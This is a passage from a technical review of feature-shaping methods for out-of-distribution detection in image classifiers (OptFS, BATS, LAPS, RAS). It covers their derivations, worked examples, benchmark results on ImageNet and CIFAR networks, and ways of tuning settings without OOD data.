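Suppose three intervals have average ID contributions of −0.5, 2 and 1. The Euclidean length of this vector is √5.25, or about 2.29, so each contribution is scaled by √3/2.29, or about 0.76, to give the interval's multiplier. The table shows these multipliers applied to two inputs, with rounded entries and no bias.

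| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | −0.38 | 1.51 | 0.76 | |
| ID input, before | −0.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| ID input, after | 0.23 | 3.33 | 0.68 | 4.23 |
| OOD input, before | −0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| OOD input, after | 0.08 | 1.06 | 1.66 | 2.80 |

The OOD input scores higher before shaping, but the ID input scores much higher afterwards, because most of its logit comes from the second interval, as is typical of ID data.

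For an input whose contributions form the list v, the shaped score equals √K ‖v‖ times the cosine of the angle between v and a. The two lists in the example have similar lengths (2.45 and 2.32), but the cosine is 0.997 for the ID input and 0.70 for the OOD input. OptFS therefore gives higher scores to inputs whose contributions are spread over the intervals in the usual ID proportions. It also gives higher scores to larger contributions, without limit, so an OOD input with exactly twice the average ID contributions would score 7.94.

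An interval's average contribution depends on the number of features in it and on their values and weights. Few ID features have very high values, so the multiplier is small there, and OptFS reduces large features much as ReAct does. Where the average contribution is negative, as it often is for low values on a ResNet-50, the multiplier reverses the features' sign.

The OptFS solution also depends on how one divides the range, so it is optimal only for a given set of intervals. If the second interval in the example were split into two with an average contribution of 1 each, all three positive intervals would have the same multiplier, 1.11. The ID input would then score 3.77 and the OOD input 3.33, a much smaller gap.

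### When the OOD average can be left out

Zhao and colleagues argue that the OOD average hardly changes the direction of the solution. If OOD images resemble ID images, their features should be similar too, so b should point in nearly the same direction as a. If OOD images are very different, their maximum logits tend to be low, so b should be short. Either way, the part of b perpendicular to a should be small.

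The argument is exact when b is a scaled-down copy of a. For example, if b = 0.6a, then a − b = 0.4a, which has the same direction as a and gives the same multipliers. If b were a scaled-up copy of a, the best multipliers would have the opposite signs.

For OOD data close to the training data, however, a small angle between a and b is not enough. The best multipliers point along a − b, and this difference is itself small when a and b are nearly equal. Let ρ be the ratio ‖b‖/‖a‖ and α the angle between a and b. The angle ψ between the OptFS multipliers and the OOD-informed ones satisfies

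tan ψ = ρ sin α / (1 − ρ cos α).

The numerator is the part of b perpendicular to a, and the denominator is a minus the part of b along a. Both are measured as lengths divided by the length of a. Dropping b is safe only if the numerator is small compared with the denominator.

Zhao and colleagues measured ρ and cos α on an ImageNet ResNet-50 for eight OOD datasets. They also compared OptFS with multipliers computed from each test dataset's OOD images. The angles ψ below are approximate because they are derived from the paper's rounded figures.

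| OOD dataset | ρ | cos α | ψ | AUROC, OptFS | AUROC, with OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | 19° | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | 12° | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| SUN | 0.55 | 0.98 | 13° | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Places | 0.59 | 0.99 | 11° | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.56 | 0.98 | 14° | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | about 50° | 59.3% | 70.2% |
| Textures | 0.51 | 0.96 | 16° | 95.5% | 95.8% |
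| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.84 | 19° | 99.3% | 99.3% |

On seven of the eight datasets, ψ is below 20° and the OOD data change AUROC by less than half a point. The exception is ImageNet-O, where the OOD data raise AUROC by almost 11 points.

The component of b perpendicular to a is about the same for ImageNet-O (0.13) and iNaturalist (0.12), but it matters much more for ImageNet-O because the denominator is only 0.10, compared with 0.53 for iNaturalist. The smaller angle between a and b for ImageNet-O therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OptFS should work better there. Because of rounding, ψ for ImageNet-O could be anywhere from 42° to 58°.

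OptFS achieves a fraction cos ψ of the largest possible gap between average ID and OOD logits. This fraction is about 98% for iNaturalist but only about 60% for ImageNet-O.

These measurements cover only one network. For the others, the evidence is indirect, because noise stands in for the missing OOD images. Zhao and colleagues generated 50,000 noise images from a normal distribution and 50,000 from a uniform one, and computed multipliers from ImageNet and each set of noise. Averaged over eight networks and eight OOD datasets, AUROC was 83.0% with normal noise, 82.8% with uniform noise and 83.2% with OptFS, so subtracting an average for noise gave no improvement. But noise is very unlike the training images, so this does not test the weak point of the argument. On ImageNet-O, normal noise raised the ResNet-50's AUROC only from 59.3% to 60.9%.

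Mondal and colleagues object to removing the OOD data from the problem, because in their theory the best shaping function depends on how OOD features are distributed. They suggest that OptFS may implicitly assume normally distributed OOD features, since their theory produces a similar curve for such features when the compression penalty is weak. The similar curves are suggestive, but the derivation of OptFS requires only that the average OOD contributions be roughly a scaled-down copy of the ID ones, which many distributions besides the normal could satisfy.

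### Intervals, limits and the predicted class

OptFS still requires choosing the number of intervals and the range they cover. It sets features outside that range to zero. Zhao and colleagues used 100 intervals and the same percentile limits for every network and dataset.

On the ResNet-50, ten intervals were enough for most of the improvement over the energy score, and one was enough for a large part of it. With one interval, the multiplier is 1, so the function only removes features outside the range. The range starts at zero on this network, so the function removes values above 3.88, which is about two of an image's 2,048 features on average. This fits the earlier finding that ReAct helps considerably even when it clips only the top 1% of features.

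With 100 intervals, removing the extreme values hardly matters, because the multipliers already reduce them. These are the ResNet-50 results for different upper limits:

| Upper percentile | Upper limit | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.65 | 42.4% | 87.9% |
| 99.9 | 3.88 | 41.8% | 88.1% |
| 99 | 2.28 | 41.0% | 88.5% |
| 95 | 1.35 | 47.9% | 86.4% |

Zhao and colleagues kept the 99.9th percentile in their main experiments, although the 99th worked slightly better on this network.

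The derivation's other assumption, that shaping leaves the predicted class unchanged, rarely fails on ImageNet training images. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the exceptions matter with a version that recomputes the predicted classes after shaping, updates the multipliers, and repeats this ten times. Its average AUROC was 83.2%, the same as OptFS's.

### Results on eight ImageNet networks

The test of published settings on eight ImageNet networks, described earlier, also included OptFS. Zhao and colleagues derived OptFS for the maximum logit and combined it with both that score and the energy score. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight OOD datasets, with average FPR95 in the last column.

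| Method | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | ViT | Swin | MLP-Mixer | All eight | FPR95, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.8% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% |
| Maximum logit | 81.8% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 66.3% |
| ReAct | 86.0% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 77.8% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| ASH-S | 89.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 84.1% |
| OptFS, maximum logit | 87.2% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 83.2% | 65.5% |
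| OptFS, energy score | 87.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 77.0% | 83.0% | 67.6% |

OptFS has the highest average AUROC, 1.9 points above ReAct. With the maximum logit, it beats MSP on six of the eight networks and trails it by at most 1.9 points on the other two, both Mixers. It is not the best rule on the networks that the older rules were designed for, such as the ResNet-50, where it reaches 88.1% and ASH-S reaches 90.3%.

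The advantage is much smaller on FPR95, where OptFS improves on the plain maximum logit by less than one point on average. Among the six transformers and Mixers, it has a lower FPR95 than the maximum logit only on Swin-B. On Swin-S, for example, it raises AUROC from 78.7% to 84.5% but also raises FPR95 from 62.4% to 66.9%. One possible reason is that OptFS gives unusually low scores to some ID images, which lowers the threshold.

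The size of the AUROC gain also depends on the choice of test sets. On ViT-B/16, OptFS raises the maximum logit's average AUROC from 72.6% to 82.6%. Nearly 60% of this gain comes from two test sets, MNIST digits, where AUROC rises from 58.7% to 88.1%, and ImageNet-O, where it rises from 54.3% to 71.8%. On Species, it rises by only 1.5 points.

PLF, the piecewise linear function with seven settings, is a useful comparison because it is element-wise, like OptFS. When Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF on noise images, OptFS was 0.7 to 0.9 points behind it on ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and ViT-L/16, and 1.6 points ahead on ViT-B/16, even though OptFS does not search over shapes.

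### Why OptFS loses to the maximum logit on Mixers

On the MLP-Mixers, OptFS lowers the maximum logit's AUROC by almost four points. The lack of OOD data cannot explain this drop, because on the smaller Mixer, multipliers that Zhao and colleagues computed from both ImageNet and OOD data (iNaturalist) do no better. Their average AUROC is 78.3%, compared with 78.5% for OptFS and 83.0% for the plain maximum logit.

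On iNaturalist itself, the multipliers computed with iNaturalist data reach 84.8%, compared with 82.4% for OptFS and 89.5% for no shaping. No shaping is the same as setting every multiplier to 1, which also satisfies the constraint ‖θ‖ = √K. Apart from the effect of removing extreme features, the OOD-informed multipliers should therefore separate the average ID and OOD logits at least as widely as no shaping does, yet detection is almost five points worse.

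The fault on this network is probably in the objective, which considers only average logits and ignores how widely the scores vary.

Shaping each feature separately may also limit performance. On the ResNet-50, element-wise multipliers computed from each test dataset's own OOD images average 89.5%, below the 90.3% of ASH-S, a whole-vector rule that uses no OOD averages. Zhao and colleagues describe formulating an optimisation problem that includes whole-vector functions as an important direction for future work.

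### Tests by other researchers

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested OptFS on ten ImageNet networks in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. OptFS averaged 84.7% AUROC and 58.1% FPR95, compared with 81.0% and 65.5% for MSP. Their results table separates the three networks with rectified features from the other seven, and near-OOD from far-OOD data.

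| Method | Rectified, near | Rectified, far | Others, near | Others, far | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.4% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 84.6% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 76.1% | 92.6% | 73.2% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| SCALE | 79.3% | 95.6% | 58.5% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| OptFS | 75.7% | 93.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% | 84.7% |
| Anti-coherence | 80.0% | 95.9% | 75.1% | 90.3% | 85.8% |

OptFS had a higher average AUROC than MSP on all ten networks, with gains from 0.3 points on DeiT3-B to 6.8 on ResNet-101. Anti-coherence, which lowers the scores of inputs with much evidence against the predicted class, was the only other shaping method in the test that outperformed MSP on all ten.

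Nearly all of the gain is on far-OOD data. On the two near-OOD sets, OptFS beats MSP on NINCO by 1.6 points on average but does worse than MSP on SSB-hard by 2.5 points, and this pattern holds on every network.

Regmi suggests that such losses arise when a near-OOD image has features like those of ID images, because reshaping the features can then distort useful information in the original logits. Results on SSB-hard only partly support this. Compared with the plain maximum logit, OptFS lowers AUROC on six of the ten networks, including the ResNet-50 (from 72.8% to 71.1%), but raises it on the other four, including Swin-B (from 65.2% to 68.9%).

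Kim and colleagues used some OOD data in their test to choose the number of intervals. They picked from seven options by AUROC on OpenOOD's tuning set, which gave Zhao and colleagues' value of 100 for five networks and values from 3 to 50 for the rest. The multipliers still came from ID data alone.

Regmi's test of eight ImageNet networks is less favourable. OptFS averaged 73.9% on near-OOD data and 89.7% on far-OOD data, compared with 70.3% and 85.1% for MSP, but two networks were clear exceptions:

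| Network | Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y-16 | MSP | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| RegNet-Y-16 | Energy score | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| RegNet-Y-16 | OptFS | 75.2% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | MSP | 80.8% | 87.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | Energy score | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | OptFS | 75.3% | 83.6% |

On RegNet, OptFS lowers the energy score's near-OOD AUROC by almost ten points. This result is the more surprising one because the energy score works very well on RegNet, and the network's features are rectified, so negative features cannot be the cause. Nobody has measured a and b on this network to see whether the argument for dropping the OOD average fails there.

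The two studies also get different results for AdaSCALE, which sets a different percentile for each image. In Regmi's test, AdaSCALE-A beats OptFS by 6.6 points on near-OOD data and 3.1 on far-OOD data, but in Kim and colleagues' test it is 1.7 points behind overall. Part of the difference is probably because only Regmi's test includes ImageNet-O, on which OptFS does particularly badly.

Regmi also changed the input images without recalculating any settings. On the ResNet-50, a mild blur lowered OptFS's AUROC from 71.0% to 69.7% on near-OOD data and from 93.9% to 92.2% on far-OOD data. Strong JPEG compression changed both results by less than one percentage point.

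### Results on small images

OptFS does not solve the problems that other shaping rules have with small images. Zhao and colleagues tested it on three networks for each CIFAR dataset. The table compares the energy score before and after shaping with OptFS.

| Network | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, OptFS | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, OptFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | 93.5% | 94.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
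| ViT-B/16 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.8% | 71.8% | 75.3% | 74.7% |
| Average | 91.2% | 87.7% | 81.4% | 81.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the average falls by 3.5 points, almost entirely because of the Mixer. Using the maximum logit with OptFS makes the drop smaller, but the average is still only 88.3%. Both versions of OptFS do better than every hand-designed rule in the same test. Zhao and colleagues conclude that feature shaping in general seems ineffective on datasets of this size.

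OptFS can also harm detection on architectures other than Mixers. In Regmi's results, averaged over a wide ResNet and a DenseNet-101, OptFS performed worse than the energy score in all four comparisons. The largest loss was on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell from 81.1% to 73.0%.

With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the search by Kim and colleagues selected a single interval, the mildest setting. At that setting, OptFS differs from the plain maximum logit only in removing the most extreme features and omitting the bias. AUROC still fell from 89.6% to 88.8%.

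## Can inputs be matched to a typical in-distribution feature profile?

OptFS uses ID data to compute a multiplier for each range of feature values. A detector can also use ID data to learn which values the features usually take, then move a new input's unusual values towards them before computing the energy score. BATS and LAPS do this by clipping each feature to a typical range. Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) replaces every input's feature values with the same set of values, keeping only the rank order of the originals.

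### BATS: a range for each feature

ReAct caps every feature at the same value. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, give each feature its own range instead. They expect the classifier to handle values far from a feature's average less reliably, because such values are rare in training. Their method, BATS, clips each feature to the range from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, where μ and σ are that feature's mean and standard deviation on the training data and λ is the same for the whole layer.

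BATS needs no training images because a batch normalisation layer already stores μ and σ. The layer's learned offset and scale are the mean and standard deviation of its output on the training data. Layer normalisation works on one input at a time, so its offset and scale do not describe how a feature varies over the training set. BATS therefore cannot be used on ViTs, Swin transformers, ConvNeXts or Mixers, which use layer normalisation.

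BATS clips just before the ReLU. When the lower limit is negative, the ReLU would set everything below it to zero anyway, and BATS amounts to ReAct with a separate cap for each feature. For a normally distributed feature in this case, clipping leaves a fraction

C(λ) = 2Φ(λ) − 1 − 2λφ(λ) + 2λ²[1 − Φ(λ)]

of the variance before the ReLU, and lowers the average after the ReLU by

σ(φ(λ) − λ[1 − Φ(λ)]),

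where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Lower variance makes the scores of ID images more consistent, but the change in the average distorts the features. The best balance differs greatly between networks, as the values of λ they used show:

| Network | λ | Variance left | Fall in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 99.5% | 0.0004σ |
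| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.25 | 66% | 0.05σ |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.7 | 32% | 0.14σ |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.4 | 13% | 0.23σ |

On the four ImageNet test sets used for ReAct, BATS raised the energy score's average AUROC on a ResNet-50 from 85.8% to 94.3%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct. It also beat ReAct by 1.3 points on a DenseNet-121 and 2.3 on MobileNetV2, and by 0.6 to 1.4 points on four CIFAR networks.

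The exception was Tiny ImageNet, the only one of the CIFAR test sets that OpenOOD classes as near-OOD. BATS raised the energy score's FPR95 there on all four CIFAR networks, for example from 17.6% to 25.2% on the CIFAR-10 wide ResNet. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the distortion from clipping. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, raising λ from 3 to 8 brought FPR95 back down to 15.1%, close to the plain energy score's 15.2%, since clipping at eight standard deviations changes almost nothing.

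For networks without batch normalisation, Zhu and colleagues measured μ and σ on 1,500 training images. Using these values with λ = 1 raised the energy score's AUROC on a ViT-B/16 from 92.3% to 94.2%. That ViT was an unusually easy case because it had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset. Its plain energy score already reached 98.6% on iNaturalist. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K, and its plain energy score reached 79.3% on iNaturalist.

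### LAPS: adjusting the width of each range

With BATS, every range extends the same number of standard deviations from its feature's mean. He, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adjust that number for each feature by comparing the feature with the layer as a whole. Their method, LAPS, measures a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each feature on ID data, and averages them over all features to get μ̄ and σ̄. The limits for feature i are:

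- upper: μᵢ + σᵢ[λ + m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ)]
- lower: μᵢ − σᵢ[λ − m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ)]

If a feature's mean is below average, its range extends further above the mean and less far below it. If the feature varies less than average, its range extends further on both sides. For example, with λ = 1.5, m = 0.6, n = 1 and layer averages μ̄ = 0.4 and σ̄ = 0.5, a feature with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.3 has a range from −0.27 to 0.75. With m and n set to zero, the range would be −0.25 to 0.65.

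LAPS doesn't need batch normalisation, so Kim and colleagues could test it on all ten of their ImageNet networks. These are the averages over OpenOOD's five test sets:

| Method | Three rectified, AUROC | Three rectified, FPR95 | Seven others, AUROC | Seven others, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5% | 70.4% | 81.2% | 63.4% |
| ReAct | 86.0% | 53.8% | 80.4% | 70.8% |
| LAPS | 86.7% | 49.8% | 83.2% | 66.5% |
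| OptFS | 86.5% | 51.6% | 84.0% | 60.9% |

Across the ten networks, LAPS averages an AUROC of 84.3% and an FPR95 of 61.5%, slightly worse than OptFS on both. It has the highest AUROC of the 13 methods in the main comparison on SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B. Its AUROC is higher than MSP's on eight networks and at most 0.4 points lower on the other two, ViT-B/16 and EfficientNet-B1. However, its FPR95 is worse than MSP's on five of the seven networks without rectified features.

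LAPS made little difference on the small-image networks. Its AUROC was 90.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for the energy score, and 79.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.5%.

These results depend on tuning with OOD images. Kim and colleagues chose λ, m and n together from 108 combinations, using OpenOOD's tuning sets. The chosen λ ran from 0.5 on MobileNetV2 to 3.0 on EfficientNet-B1, the lowest and highest values they tried. LAPS therefore takes the centre of each range from ID data, but not the width.

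*TSRE* (2025) raises a different objection, that real features do not follow the normal distribution that such ranges assume. A range defined by a mean and a standard deviation extends equally far above and below the mean, which suits a symmetric distribution. With λ = 2, it cuts 2.3% of the values on each side of a normal distribution. For an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, it cuts 5% from the top and nothing from the bottom. *TSRE* also criticises BATS for overlooking differences between channels. This is only partly fair, because BATS uses the same λ for every feature but a separate μ and σ for each.

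### RAS: the same values in a different order

RAS needs neither a range nor an assumption about the distribution. Guglielmo and Masana designed it to work in four steps:

1. For each ID image, sort the features from largest to smallest.
2. Average the sorted lists position by position. The result is a reference profile, whose first entry is the average largest feature, whose second is the average second-largest, and so on.
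3. For a new input, replace its largest feature with the first entry of the profile, its second-largest with the second entry, and so on. Each new value goes where the old one was.
4. Pass the new features through the head and compute the energy score.

Suppose the profile is (2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5) and the predicted class has weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, −0.2) and no bias. The score is the maximum logit.

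| Input | Original features | Original score | Features after RAS | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ID) | (3, 2, 1, 0.2) | 3.66 | (2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | 2.90 |
| Unfamiliar (OOD) | (7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | 5.65 | (2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1) | 2.25 |

The unfamiliar input loses the advantage of its peak of 7. Its second-largest value is in the third feature, whose weight is only 0.1, so the profile's 1.5 adds little to the score. The familiar input's features are in the same order as the weights, which gives the highest possible logit for this class, 2.90. The opposite order gives the lowest, 0.65, so every input's logit for this class now lies within that range. In effect, the score measures how well the order of the features agrees with the order of the class's weights.

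RAS discards all information about feature size. An input with features (0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) would also score 2.90, although its original score was only 0.05. This is a disadvantage when OOD images have unusually weak features. If the weights were equal, as in the four-feature example used for ReAct and SCALE, RAS would give every input the same score.

### RAS on eight combinations of dataset and network

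Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with the plain energy score, ReAct, DICE, SCALE and the three versions of ASH. They tuned the other shaping methods on held-out OOD data, while RAS has no settings to tune. The table gives averages over OpenOOD's test sets, with the best competing method in brackets.

| ID data and network | Best other AUROC | RAS AUROC | Best other FPR95 | RAS FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
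| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0% (energy) | 90.2% | 48.2% (energy) | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 81.5% (ASH-S) | 82.1% | 54.3% (ASH-S) | 52.3% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 90.5% (ASH-S) | 89.5% | 38.2% (ASH-S) | 36.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 90.4% (SCALE) | 86.6% | 34.0% (SCALE) | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.3% (ReAct) | 83.8% | 49.0% (ReAct) | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 77.9% (ReAct) | 83.3% | 69.5% (ReAct) | 46.3% |
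| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 80.9% (ReAct) | 84.9% | 64.1% (ReAct) | 45.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.1% (ReAct) | 81.5% | 65.2% (DICE) | 55.2% |

Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS outperforms every other method in all settings except the ImageNet ResNet-50. This is true of FPR95 but not of AUROC. On AUROC, RAS also loses on ImageNet-200 and EfficientNet-B0, so it leads in only five of the eight settings. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is 0.2 points, far less than the standard deviation of 1.4 points across the three networks tested.

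The FPR95 figures appear to follow OpenOOD's convention, which treats OOD images as the positive class. For MSP on the ResNet-50 with iNaturalist, Guglielmo and Masana report an FPR95 of 43.3% and Kim and colleagues report 52.7%, although both report an AUROC of 88.4%. Under OpenOOD's convention, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring OOD images. RAS limits how high those scores can be, which may be why it does better on FPR95 than on AUROC.

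RAS shows its clearest gains on the two ConvNeXts and the ViT, where negative features make ASH and SCALE unreliable. Guglielmo and Masana do not report MSP for these networks, but Kim and colleagues found that it had AUROCs of 80.6% on ViT-B/16 and 80.3% on ConvNeXt-B. Their AUROCs for the energy score are within two points of Guglielmo and Masana's, so RAS is probably about one point better than MSP on the ViT and four or five points better on ConvNeXt-B. LAPS reached 80.3% on ViT-B/16 and 84.8% on ConvNeXt-B, so RAS performs about as well without any tuning on OOD images.

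Four of the tuned methods (SCALE, ASH-S, ASH-B and ReAct) have a higher AUROC than RAS on the ResNet-50. Like other shaping methods, RAS helps mostly on far-OOD data. It raises the energy score's AUROC from 90.6% to 95.2% on iNaturalist but lowers it from 72.1% to 71.0% on SSB-hard.

AdaSCALE, which chooses a percentile for each image, is a stronger competitor. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, the better of its two versions has a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight settings, by 0.3 to 5.1 points. But RAS has the lower FPR95 in six settings. RAS is also much faster, adding only 6% to the time the energy score takes on a ResNet-18.

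Guglielmo and Masana also state that RAS improves detection whichever score follows it, but their tables include exceptions. RAS helped GEN, a score based on softmax probabilities, in all four of OpenOOD's main setups. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, however, it lowered AUROC from 81.6% to 80.8% with MSP and from 84.3% to 82.5% with ViM, which combines the logits with a feature vector's distance from the main directions of the ID data.

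### Raising, lowering and the spread of scores

ReAct only lowers features, while RAS also raises those that are below the profile at their rank. To separate the two effects, Guglielmo and Masana tested versions that only raise or only lower. The table shows the average change in the energy score's AUROC, in points. (The gains for full RAS differ slightly from those in the main comparison.)

| ID data | Raise only | Lower only | Both (RAS) |
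|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet | +2.2 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Each change helps on average, and combining them works best on three of the datasets. The gain from raising low values is more surprising, because VRA and ASH set low values to zero.

On CIFAR-10, lowering alone works much better than full RAS. The largest features of OOD images on this network tend to be weaker than those of ID images, so raising them reduces a useful difference. Full RAS raised the average score on SVHN house numbers from 5.8 to 6.8 and lowered the average on CIFAR-10 images from 9.1 to 8.7, and AUROC on SVHN fell by 3 points.

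RAS also brings the average ID and OOD scores closer together on the other three datasets, but it still improves detection there because it narrows the spread of scores even more. A rough way to compare the two effects is to divide the gap between the averages by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the ID and OOD scores. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a higher ratio would always mean a higher AUROC. The table uses Guglielmo and Masana's figures, averaged over the OOD sets.

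| ID data | Gap, energy | Gap, RAS | ID spread, energy | ID spread, RAS | Ratio, energy | Ratio, RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-200 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| ImageNet | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 1.21 |

The ratio rises most on the two ImageNet datasets, where AUROC also improves most, and falls slightly on CIFAR-10, where AUROC hardly changes. This supports Zhu and colleagues' argument that reducing variance can be worth some distortion. It also shows a weakness of objectives based only on the gap between averages, such as the one behind OptFS. RAS narrows that gap and still improves detection.

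Making feature vectors more uniform can also help distance-based detectors. After RAS, all vectors have the same length because they contain the same numbers. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, RAS lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 from 69.5% to 41.0%. Rescaling the vectors to equal length, without RAS, lowered it to 46.2%, so most of the gain comes from equalising the lengths.

### Accuracy and the amount of ID data

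Classifying from the changed features barely reduces accuracy. The largest loss in the eight settings was 0.2 points, on ImageNet-200, and accuracy on ViT-B/16 stayed at 81.1%. The order of the features therefore carries nearly all the information the head needs to choose a class, though their sizes can still help detect OOD images.

Guglielmo and Masana computed the profile from the whole training set in their main experiments, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, RAS improved on the energy score with a profile from only a few images. Unlabelled images that the network had not been trained on worked almost as well as training images, so a user without access to the training set can still build a profile.

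Guglielmo and Masana tried more detailed profiles, computing one for each ImageNet class and applying the profile of the predicted class, but this lowered AUROC on OpenImage-O from 91.7% to 88.9%.

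## How are the settings chosen without out-of-distribution data?

Most shaping rules require developers to choose at least one number, such as ReAct's cap or ASH's percentile. The best number depends on the OOD data, even though the rule itself does not use them. Developers usually find it by trying several values on OOD images or a substitute.

| Method | Settings to choose |
|---|---|
| RAS | none |
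| ReAct | the cap |
| ASH, SCALE | the percentile |
| DICE | the share of weights to remove |
| k-NN | the number of neighbours k |
| BFAct | the level t and the steepness N |
| VRA | a lower and an upper threshold (VRA+ also adds a constant) |
| LAPS | λ, m and n |
| PLF | seven numbers for its lines and breakpoints |

OptFS also needs a number of intervals and a range, but Zhao and colleagues used the same values for every network.

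Copying a published setting to another network can lose most of a rule's benefit. Djurisic and colleagues used the 65th percentile for ASH-B on an ImageNet ResNet-50. On a DenseNet-121, the same percentile lowered the energy score's FPR95 only from 50.4% to 47.1%, while the 90th lowered it to 30.4%. For ASH-S on VGG-16, the published 90th percentile lowered FPR95 only from 54.3% to 52.1%, while the 99th lowered it to 41.5%. A user without OOD images could not have known which percentile to prefer.

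### Tuning on a benchmark's OOD images

According to Zhang and colleagues, several early studies chose their settings on the test data, which makes results look better than they would be in use. OpenOOD avoids this by providing separate tuning sets. The OOD images in these sets come from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet benchmarks, and from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet (1,000 images in total) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

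The tuning and test classes do not overlap, but the rest of Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD test set for CIFAR, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. A deployed detector would rarely have tuning images so similar to the images it later receives.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal and colleagues measured how much a detector's performance depends on the dataset used to tune it. They tuned the same detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD and recorded the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 on each test set. On both a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, the variation was large enough to change which detector performed best. A published ranking may therefore partly reflect the choice of tuning set.

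### Noise and adversarial images

The simplest substitute for OOD images is random noise. Sun and colleagues drew every pixel independently from a normal distribution and used the resulting images to choose ReAct's percentile. They checked that noise produced the same kind of skewed, erratic features as real OOD images. Xu and colleagues also tuned VRA+ on noise, choosing among 120 combinations of four lower thresholds, five upper thresholds and six constants. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses noise to choose three settings.

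Another substitute is an adversarial image, an ID image with a small change that makes the classifier's error larger. Mondal and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the image, L is the training loss and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The image looks almost the same to a person when ε is small, but it should lie in a region where training images are rare. Mondal and colleagues present this as an idea from outside the OOD literature. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), however, credits Lee and colleagues with having already proposed adversarial examples for tuning OOD detectors.

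Each substitute has its own setting, either the noise level or ε. Mondal and colleagues try three values of each, tune the detector separately for every value, and test it on newly sampled tuning data. They keep the value with the highest AUROC. However, a high AUROC does not show that the substitute images resemble real OOD images, because it may only mean that they were easy to detect.

### Leaving out classes

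Mondal and colleagues' own method makes OOD data out of the training set:

1. Choose M classes at random and train a new network on the remaining classes. Images of the M held-out classes are now OOD for this network.
2. Repeat this with other random choices to get N networks.
3. For each network, draw S tuning sets with equal numbers of ID and held-out images.
4. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets.
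5. Repeat the process for several values of M, test each result on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the settings with the highest AUROC.
6. Use those settings on the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

If φ stands for the detector's settings, step 4 maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j).

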